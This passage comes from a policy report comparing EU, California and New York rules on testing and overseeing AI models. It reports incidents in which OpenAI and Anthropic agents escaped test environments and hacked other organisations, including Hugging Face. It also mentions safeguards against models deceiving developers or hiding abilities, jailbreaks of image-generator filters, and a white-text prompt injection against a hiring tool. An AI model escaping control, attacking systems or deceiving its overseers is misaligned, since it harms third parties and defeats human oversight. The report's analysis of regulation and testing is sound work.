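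The first of these does not cover Article 55, which contains the duty to evaluate. If a company ran poor tests, the Commission could fine it, but Article 93 does not clearly let the Commission order better ones. To require safeguards, the Commission would have to do its own evaluation of the model, so its ability to test matters even if it rarely does so. It could require a company to withdraw a model, a more drastic step, without an evaluation. But it would probably want test results first, because every measure has to be "necessary and appropriate" and the company could challenge it in court.

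A company can avoid an order by offering commitments during a "structured dialogue" with the AI Office. The Commission can then make those commitments binding and close the matter.

The implementing regulation adds a faster route for emergencies. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding that the company has infringed the Act, not an evaluation. This is probably the Commission's strongest power over a release, but it may be the easiest to challenge. The Act's articles on these proceedings do not mention interim measures, so a company could argue that the Commission has used a procedural regulation to give itself a new power.

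Under the European Commission's text of *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a company for infringing the Act, withholding information or giving misleading information, ignoring a measure, or refusing access for an evaluation. The maximum fine for each is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if its turnover is below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. Because the maximum is the same in every case, a company with something to hide gains little by refusing access, as far as the fine goes.

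The Commission can fine a company only if it acted intentionally or negligently. It must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It must also take account of commitments under a code of practice, which gives some support to companies' hope that signing would reduce their fines. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The Commission normally has five years from the conduct to impose one, but each request for information or access restarts the period, up to a total of ten years, so it could fine a company long after the model has been retired.

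### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. His firm represents model makers in dealings with the AI Office. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but that is probably the day the requests became public. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, announced them in a post that weekend, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

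The Commission sent two sets of questions. One covered safety and security, independent external evaluations, and how companies monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Makers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about Article 55. Some leading developers received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU orders leading AI labs to detail security practices*.

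Virkkunen later told reporters in Lisbon that using external experts to test a very capable model is an obligation under the Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). That requirement is in the Code, not in Article 55. If the Commission enforces her reading, developers that have refused the Code, such as Meta, would in effect have to accept its most contested part.

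According to the European Commission, the scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. The same day, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that Virkkunen had confirmed requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. Both American companies had admitted that their agents attacked other organisations during tests. The requests were probably the August ones, now with the recipients named, because the subjects match and in November Virkkunen mentioned only one earlier round. Some reports instead treated them as new and as a response to the attacks.

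On Friday 6 November, the Commission followed up with questions specifically about the incidents, asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many there had been, which models were involved and which had occurred in Europe. Officials had stressed in July that both companies briefed them before going public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). By November, Virkkunen acknowledged that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and lacked an overall picture. She added that companies do not always know what their agents are doing.

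There is no public sign that the Commission has evaluated a model itself. In November it was still analysing the replies to its August requests, and Virkkunen said only that a formal investigation was possible. ENISA's access to Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra is not a Commission evaluation, because ENISA is a separate agency and Article 92 gives the power to the AI Office. The Commission could have begun an evaluation without announcing it, but to check compliance, it would first have had to conclude that the companies' replies were insufficient.

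Staffing is another constraint. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies, though it is unclear whether the two figures overlap. The think tank Pour Demain found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030 (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University, whose job includes supporting model testing (European Commission, 2026, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*).

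At 20 business days per risk, the Code's example, one team testing a model for the four compulsory risks in turn would need 80 business days, or about four months. Several teams could work in parallel, and outside experts could do much of the testing, but the Office would still have to choose its cases carefully.

### Models that are still in testing

In these incidents, the agents escaped during tests, and some lawyers doubt that the Act covers tests at all. The Act excludes research and prototype models until companies place them "on the market", according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. It also has a broader exemption for research, testing and development before a model's release, but this does not extend to tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, citing Euronews, reports that experts therefore consider the Act inapplicable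 to the incidents.

A Commission official partly disagrees. In a statement that Punto Informatico quotes, the official says that the Commission will not apply the rules during the testing phase, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

The experts' reading fits the wording better. The exemption depends on whether the company has placed the model on the market, which in ordinary usage means supplying it to customers. When an agent escapes and breaks into another company's servers, nobody has supplied it to anyone. The exemption leaves out operation in real-world conditions, and the official could argue that this includes an agent loose on the internet. But that exception seems to concern trials that a company sets up deliberately, and nobody planned these attacks.

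The Commission's best textual support for applying the Act to unreleased models is probably the mention of development risks in Article 55. It would be strange if the Act required companies to manage those risks but did not apply when they materialised. However, a company could read the article as requiring only that it deal with development risks by the time it releases the model, which would leave unreleased models outside the Act.

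Some cases may not need a ruling on this point. Stan identifies one of the two OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face as Sol, the company's flagship. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, an exemption for models that have not yet reached the market would offer OpenAI little protection. However, the July attack took place before the Commission had any enforcement powers, and a company could object to a fine for conduct before that date, even though the duties had applied since August 2025.

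The dispute therefore matters most for models that companies have not released, including those they keep for internal use. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The Act's wording makes that doubtful, and under the official's position the Commission could not evaluate an unreleased model that stays inside its test environment. But the interim measures in the July regulation are hard to reconcile with such a narrow view, since an order to keep a model off the market would be most useful before its launch.

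No court has considered the Commission's reading of its power to test models. OpenAI and Anthropic answered the August requests, and the Commission does not need to defend its reading as long as companies cooperate. The question would probably reach the Court of Justice only if a company refused access to an unreleased model and the Commission fined it.

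## The EU's tests for high-risk systems and banned uses

The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models apply however the models are used. Another part of the Act covers finished systems sold for a stated purpose, such as choosing job applicants or reading medical scans. If such a system counts as "high-risk", its maker must show before sale that it does its job accurately and safely enough. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has also banned systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Whether a general image generator falls under that ban depends largely on how well its safeguards work.

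### Which systems are high-risk

The high-risk class depends on how a system is used and has no compute threshold. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive areas, including recruitment, credit scoring, education, biometrics and law enforcement, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

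Suppose a company sells a tool that scores job applicants from 0 to 100 based on their applications, so that an employer can interview the top twenty. Annex III lists recruitment as a high-risk use, but Article 6(3) exempts systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, which might include converting CVs into a common format. The exemption never applies to profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, such as likely performance at work. Scoring applicants is profiling, so the tool is high-risk. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* quotes a warning that this rule "matters enormously for HR systems".

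Under the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, which were still not final in November, the tool stays high-risk even if a human makes the final hiring decision. Under the same draft, the company also cannot avoid this classification by forbidding recruitment in its terms of use if its marketing promotes the tool to recruiters.

### Testing a recruitment tool

Article 9 requires the company to test the tool before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. The company chooses both the metrics and the thresholds. It might require the tool to match the decisions of a panel of experienced recruiters on at least 85% of applications, and to shortlist women at no less than 90% of the rate for men. It then runs the tool on 10,000 past applications, half from women. The tool matches the panel's decisions 88% of the time, but it shortlists 1,000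 men and only 820 women, a ratio of 82%. The tool has failed the company's second threshold, so the company has to change it or reduce the risk in some other way.

Fixing the thresholds before testing stops the company from lowering them once it has seen the results, but the company can still choose convenient metrics. The same tool would have passed under the 85% rule alone. If the recruiters on the panel favoured men, a tool that copied them would look accurate. The Act requires providers to look for bias and correct it, but does not prescribe a measure of bias or a pass mark.

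Testing for ethnic bias also requires data on applicants' ethnicity, which EU law generally forbids companies from processing. Article 4a, added in 2026, allows this processing where it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. Employers that use the tool can rely on the same permission in exceptional cases.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the tool's life. In the instructions for use, the company must state how accurate the tool is and how it measured this. Robustness means coping with errors and inconsistencies, so the company might test whether an applicant's score changes when the same CV arrives as a scan or in a different layout. For cybersecurity, it has to consider people who try to manipulate the tool, such as an applicant who hides an instruction in white text telling it to rank their application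 first. If the tool keeps learning from employers' choices after sale, the company must also deal with feedback loops, in which the tool's own past rankings distort what it learns next.

Article 17 requires the company to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for running its development work. These must specify which tests the company runs before, during and after development, and how often. They must also cover data management, monitoring after sale, the reporting of serious incidents and who is accountable for what. Smaller companies can use a simplified version.

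### Who checks the result

A provider shows that its system meets these requirements through a conformity assessment. For the recruitment tool, Article 43 lets the provider do the assessment itself. It checks its quality system against Article 17 and its technical documentation against the other requirements, signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database. No outsider has to test the tool or read the results before it goes on sale.

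The public part of the database includes the instructions for use, so an applicant could in principle look up the tool's declared accuracy. The company keeps the test reports but must hand them over if a national authority asks. The authority can also demand the source code if the documents and its own checks are not enough.

Some systems need a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments:

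| System | Who assesses it before sale | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment, credit, education and other non-biometric uses in Annex III | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems in Annex III | The provider or a notified body if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices, toys, lifts and other products in Annex I | Whoever the product's own safety law specifies | 2 August 2028 |

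If the law covering a product lets its manufacturer rely on harmonised standards instead of a notified body, the manufacturer can still do so when the product contains high-risk AI, according to the recitals (the explanatory preamble) of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act.

The maker of a biometric system can assess it without a notified body only by following harmonised standards or common specifications, which are substitute rules the Commission can publish. Until one of these is available, the maker has to hire a notified body. Notified bodies need designation, but the recitals allow bodies that already assess products under other EU laws to assess high-risk AI in those products for 18 months from the Omnibus's entry into force on 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties on those products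 begin, so these bodies will need designation under the AI Act to do the work after that.

The Commission is responsible for the assessment before sale when a system needs third-party assessment and falls under the AI Office's supervision, for example because one company built both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. This is the closest the AI Act comes to requiring official testing before release, and it covers a narrow set of products.

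### Why the dates moved

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them because the harmonised standards were late and member states were slow to set up supervisory authorities. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Without one, a provider has to work out for itself what an "appropriate" level of accuracy is, and the regulator may disagree.

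CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, are writing the standards. They released a draft on quality management for public comment in October 2025, but legislators still described the preparation of the standards as delayed when they signed the Omnibus in July 2026. Makers of AI products may wait longer, because the Omnibus also provides for further standards that combine the AI rules with product law, and these must build on the main set.

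The Commission had proposed linking the start of the duties to the readiness of the standards, but legislators chose fixed dates instead. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* points out that fixed dates give businesses more certainty but apply whether or not the standards are ready. Legal 500 advises companies not to plan on another extension.

Systems already on sale when the requirements take effect get a further concession. If the company first sells its recruitment tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the tool without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. This gives companies a reason to launch early, but the benefit may not last long, since software vendors update their products often and replacing the language model inside the tool would probably count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August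 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

### The ban on sexual deepfakes

Besides postponing duties, the Omnibus added two bans to Article 5, the Act's list of forbidden practices. Both began to apply on 2 December 2026. One covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material. Neither was in the Commission's original proposal. The Council and the Parliament each added a version during the negotiations, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

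The ban's obvious targets are "nudify" apps. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Koever, 2026) reports that users need only an email address and an ordinary portrait, and that the first few pictures are free. An app whose intended purpose is to make sexualised deepfakes without consent is illegal whatever safeguards it has.

General image tools are harder to regulate because depicting the human body also has lawful uses. AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, supported a ban but wanted it to spare legitimate uses (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026, *Addition to the AI Act*). The final text does not cover images made with the person's explicit consent, cartoonish depictions, or realistic pictures that do not reveal intimate parts. The ban therefore does not apply to a tool that puts a stranger in a bikini without their consent.

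The provider of a general tool breaks the law only if two conditions hold. First, the banned output must be a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design, training or capabilities, without significant technical modification (quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Second, the system must lack reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that output reliably and to correct misuse that users report or the provider observes. A generator that can produce the material is therefore legal under this ban if it has adequate safeguards.

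### Why a provider has to test its safeguards

Neither Article 5 nor the recitals require a provider of a general tool to run a test, but a provider would find it hard to know whether it meets either condition without one. For a photo editor that follows typed instructions, a sensible evaluation would run the tool with its safeguards switched off to find out whether it can undress the person in a photo, and how consistently. The provider could argue that the outcome was not reproducible if it happened once in 1,000 varied attempts, but not if one phrasing worked 40 times in 100. The law gives no figure for the cases in between.

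The provider would then switch the safeguards on and have red teamers try to get round them. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the banned output. Examples include cleaning the training data, refusal training, output filters and abuse detection. "Demonstrably" implies evidence, and *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a note by the law firm William Fry, advises providers to document their assessment of whether the banned output is foreseeable and reproducible, and to keep proof that they have tested their safeguards. The firm also doubts that contractual terms alone would be enough.

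The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output, which is stricter than the recitals' wording. A filter that stops 99% of attempts may meet the recitals' standard of sufficiently reducing the likelihood, but if users make 10,000 attempts a day, 100 images still get through. A court would start from the article, so a provider would be unwise to aim only for the recitals' standard.

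Safeguards have to withstand only foreseeable circumvention that needs no "significant technical modification", so red teamers do not have to match every attacker. A jailbreak prompt clearly counts as such circumvention, but retraining the model on pornography probably does not. Models that people download and run themselves are in between, because a user may be able to remove a filter in minutes. The recitals take a provider's release strategy, including open-source release, into account when they describe what the provider must do about reported misuse. But how authorities will deal with locally installed models, or with providers outside the EU, is unresolved, according to Berliner Zeitung's *KI-Nacktbilder sind seit 2. Dezember EU-weit verboten* (2026).

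Testing can itself be illegal. Testers can check compliance with the ban on intimate images by using photos of volunteers who consent, but nobody can consent to child sexual abuse material, and generating it is generally a crime. The recitals say that the ban should not prevent red teaming and evaluation to check compliance where national law recognises a defence for such work, so a tester's protection depends on the country. Testers can reduce the legal risk by measuring how often the tool blocks a request before it generates anything, although this does not test the output filter.

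### Enforcement and the draft guidelines

Unlike the rules for recruitment tools, the ban makes no concession for systems already on sale, so existing generators had to comply by 2 December. The ban has no approval step, and a provider shows its evidence when an authority asks for it, perhaps after a complaint, but does not have to publish it. The AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, while national authorities supervise most of the others. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. The percentage is 3% for breaches of the duties on models.

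On the day the ban took effect, the Commission also asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they do to stop nudify apps from spreading (The Brussels Times, 2026). It did so under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms.

The Commission published draft guidelines on the new bans the same day, with comments open until 8 January 2027. According to *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală*, a Romanian news report, the draft explains how the bans apply and supplements the Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the older prohibitions. Berliner Zeitung expects the guidelines to settle which safeguards count as adequate for image generators, which it considers the main open question. Until the final version appears, providers have to base their tests on the recitals and a draft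 that may still change.

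## California and New York: publish what was tested

California's and New York's laws on frontier AI require the largest developers to write, publish and follow their own safety rules, and each state's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own rules. Neither law sets a standard for tests, as the EU's code of practice does for the most capable models.

Governor Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and the new law took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). SB 1047 would have required safety testing of some models before release (The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) largely copies SB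 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Which developers SB 53 covers

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. The text Newsom signed, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, produces general output, and can be adapted to many tasks. As in the EU, a narrow model that designs proteins would probably fall outside the definition.

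The total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes after the original training run. If a company used 7 × 10^25 operations for the original run and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 and the model would count as a frontier model, though neither stage alone exceeds 10^26.

Most of the duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up that has raised billions for computing but has very little revenue would have only the lighter duties.

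Developers do not have to publish how much compute they used, so outsiders rely on estimates such as Epoch AI's and may be unable to tell whether the law covers a new model. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, and must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify who falls under them. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to make.

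### What counts as a catastrophic risk

SB 53 is concerned only with "catastrophic risk", so the definition of that term limits what a developer has to assess. It covers any foreseeable and material risk that a company, by building, storing, using or releasing a frontier model, will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does at least one of the following:

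- It gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, and its conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, harm to which the model did not materially contribute, and information publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

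This is much narrower than the EU's list. It leaves out large-scale manipulation, and it counts a cyberattack only if the model acts largely on its own. If a criminal gang used a model to write the code for an attack on hospitals but directed each step itself, the attack would fall outside the second category even if dozens of patients died. The EU's code would treat it as cyber offence.

To rely on the exclusion for public information, a developer has to know what a user could find without the model. A written virology exam cannot establish that, but a trial with an internet-only group, like the one by Hong and colleagues, at least addresses the question.

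### A framework that binds the company that wrote it

Every large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", the law's term for a safety framework. It must describe how the developer approaches ten topics, and half of them bear on testing:

- how it defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
- how it applies safeguards in response to those assessments;
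- how it reviews the assessments and safeguards before it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
- how it uses third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
- how it assesses and manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets round oversight.

The other topics include the security of model weights, the response to incidents, and internal governance.

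According to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, neither state's law mandates specific tests, which leaves open how much testing a company needs to do to comply. Elicitation is not among the ten topics, so a company could test only the public version of a model, with its refusals in place, and still comply if its framework allowed this. Outside evaluators are among the topics, but a developer only has to describe its approach to them, and would probably comply by saying that it uses none.

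The law's force comes from the duty to follow the framework. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for the staff of AI companies, points out that this makes the developer's commitments legally binding. The Seoul commitments also relied on companies' own frameworks, but set no penalty for breaking them.

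A company can change its framework without the state's approval, however. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This wording apparently lets a company weaken a rule, release a model under the weaker version and publish the change a few weeks later.

### What the public and the state get to see

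Frontier developers must publish a transparency report on each new or substantially modified frontier model by the time they release it. Every developer's report must state basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Large frontier developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and any other steps they took to follow their frameworks. Companies can put all this in the "system cards" that most of them already publish with new models.

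These are only summaries, and developers can redact them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer that does so must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the full version for five years. The law does not require sample test questions or an account of elicitation, both of which the EU's code requires in reports to the AI Office. But those reports are confidential, while anyone can read California's.

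A company does not have to publish a transparency report for a model it uses only internally, because the law counts a model as deployed only when a third party can use it. But a large frontier developer must send California's disaster agency, the Office of Emergency Services, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. The statute makes them confidential and exempts them from the state's public records law, although Gluck describes them as part of the public report. So the agency may be the only outsider to learn about risks from unreleased models. The law does not require it to evaluate those models or give it power to restrict them.

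SB 53 also forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. A company that falsely claimed to have tested a model for help with biological weapons would break this rule. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

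Only the attorney general can bring a case, and only against a large frontier developer. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish or send a required document, making a forbidden statement, failing to report an incident or failing to follow the framework. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties but face no fine under this section.

A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that has just crossed the $500 million line, and a negligible share for the biggest companies. The EU's maximum for model makers is normally 3%. California could fine a company for several violations, for instance one for each model released without a promised test, but the statute has no rule for counting them.

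### New York's version

The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but only after legislators had agreed to amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, removed the ban on risky releases, the only provision under which a bad test result would have had a consequence.

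The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53, the same definition of catastrophic risk, the same ten topics for the framework, and nearly the same transparency report and ban on false statements. The main differences are these:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" the ten topics | Describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" them |
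| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has enough facts to reasonably believe, that one occurred |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Regulator | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
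| Registration | None | Required, with renewal at least every two years |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None in the Act |

Gluck thinks the change from "approaches" to "handles" may make no practical difference. The words "in detail" probably matter more. A framework of generalities might satisfy California, but New York could treat it as a failure to publish a compliant document and seek a fine. Kodama and Chen also read the Act as requiring more detail than SB 53.

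New York's regulator also has more power to develop the rules. It can write regulations to implement the Act and consider further reporting or publication requirements. It could probably make developers publish how they elicited a model's abilities or how long outside testers had with it. It is doubtful that it could require a particular test, because the extra requirements it may consider concern information. In California, the Office of Emergency Services can make regulations under SB 53 only to accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's own. Developers also need the New York office's agreement to change the schedule for their summaries on internal use, while under California's law they can set a different schedule themselves.

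To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, a large frontier developer must file a statement of its ownership and contact details and pay its share of the regulator's costs. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The regulator will publish a list of the companies that have filed, so the public will at least know which developers accept that the law covers them.

The RAISE Act applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks this limit may help the law survive a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that restricts states' power to burden trade between states. SB 53 has no such limit. A federal statute could also override both laws, and the Trump administration has sought one.

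### How compulsory outside checks dropped out

Both states considered requiring developers to bring in third parties. SB 1047 included a section on third-party audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). When Newsom vetoed the bill, he commissioned an expert report. The report was published in June 2025 and proposed third-party evaluations. SB 53 had no third-party requirement at first. Its drafters added one in July 2025, but the final text omitted it, according to CSIS.

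California removed a requirement for audits, which are not strictly outside evaluations. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the amendment required annual third-party audits of whether developers complied with their own safety protocols. The audits would have started in 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. An auditor could have checked that a company ran the tests it had promised, but would not necessarily have run any tests itself. The less a company had promised, the less the auditor would have had to check.

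TechNet, a technology trade group, opposed even this bill unless it was amended, according to a later California Assembly analysis. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that industry lobbying weakened the law. In New York, the first version of the RAISE Act required third-party evaluation. CSIS describes the opposition to this requirement as fierce, and the version that Hochul signed does not include it. On outside evaluation, both laws now require large developers only to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, so a developer can lawfully report that it used none.

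State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, predicted in February 2026 that the audit provisions could return under the state's next governor. Two other California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with outside auditors, and Illinois has made audits compulsory.

### The advantage of being vague

Because these laws punish companies for breaking their own rules, they give companies a reason to promise less. Suppose company A's framework promises an outside biosecurity group four weeks with every new model before release, while company B's says it will seek outside input where appropriate. Company A then gives its testers only three weeks, and company B releases its model with no outside testing. Company A could be fined for breaking its framework, while company B has probably broken nothing, even though its model had less scrutiny.

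The first public allegation under SB 53 depended on this kind of wording. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in its Preparedness Framework. The framework requires special safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving their developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

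OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It relied instead on proxy tests and staff judgement, which suggested that the model lacked it. The Midas Project countered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the same documents and found no ambiguity.

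On OpenAI's reading, a legal duty depended on the result of an evaluation that OpenAI designed, ran and interpreted. SB 53's good-faith exception would not settle whether OpenAI complied, because it covers only statements about compliance. A court would have to decide what the framework meant. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and there is no public sign of enforcement action. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing given "how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

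A company can also rewrite an inconvenient promise. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The reported motive was competition, not SB 53, but the change still makes a violation harder to prove, because an outsider would have to judge Anthropic's lead over its rivals as well as its safeguards.

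SB 53 allows such a change if the company publishes and justifies it. It is also uncertain whether the old pledge was ever enforceable in California. A company can keep its more ambitious promises in a voluntary policy and, to comply with the law, publish a separate framework that promises less. It could then argue that only the framework is binding, although a misleading statement about the voluntary policy might still break the ban on false statements.

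Defenders of the design can reply that publicity and whistleblowers put pressure on companies even where fines do not. The Midas Project could make its case only because OpenAI had published its framework. A company that weakens its rules has to publicly explain the change, and journalists, customers and its own staff can compare the two versions.

SB 53 also protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not retaliate against them for reporting a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, federal authorities or a superior with power to act. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence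 that it would have dismissed them anyway. Kodama and Chen add that general labour law protects all employees in California who report breaches of SB 53. Since a company breaks the law by breaking its own framework, an employee in any job who reports that it skipped a promised test is protected.

This reply has some force, but it works best when the framework is precise. An employee at company B who sees that nobody outside has tested a model has no breach to report. They can still report a substantial danger, but SB 53 doesn't let the attorney general stop a release because a model is dangerous. Publicity didn't prevent Anthropic's change either, though it ensured that people knew about it. Other laws probably put more pressure on developers to be precise. Developers that signed the EU's code must define measurable risk tiers and justify them to the AI Office, and New York will require detail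 from January.

### The attack that SB 53 did not reach

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report that two of its models had escaped an internal test in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to The Next Web, citing Politico. OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily.

The gap lies in the definition of a critical safety incident. Three of the four kinds require harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. No such harm was reported at Hugging Face. The fourth kind comes closest. It covers a model that uses deception against its developer to subvert its controls, but only outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, so an agent can break into another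 company's servers without meeting that test.

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. The company had opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it. Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The legislative session was in its last days, and Politico reported that it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time. According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Newsom had vetoed the broader SB 1047 and signed the narrower SB 53, which did not cover the attack, and Wiener called that a mistake.

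California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the attack anyway. On 29 September he subpoenaed OpenAI, which his office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He maintains that developers have a legal responsibility not to carry out or enable cyberattacks, including while testing their models. The announcement refers to California law in general and does not allege a breach of SB 53. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information and had strengthened its safeguards, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

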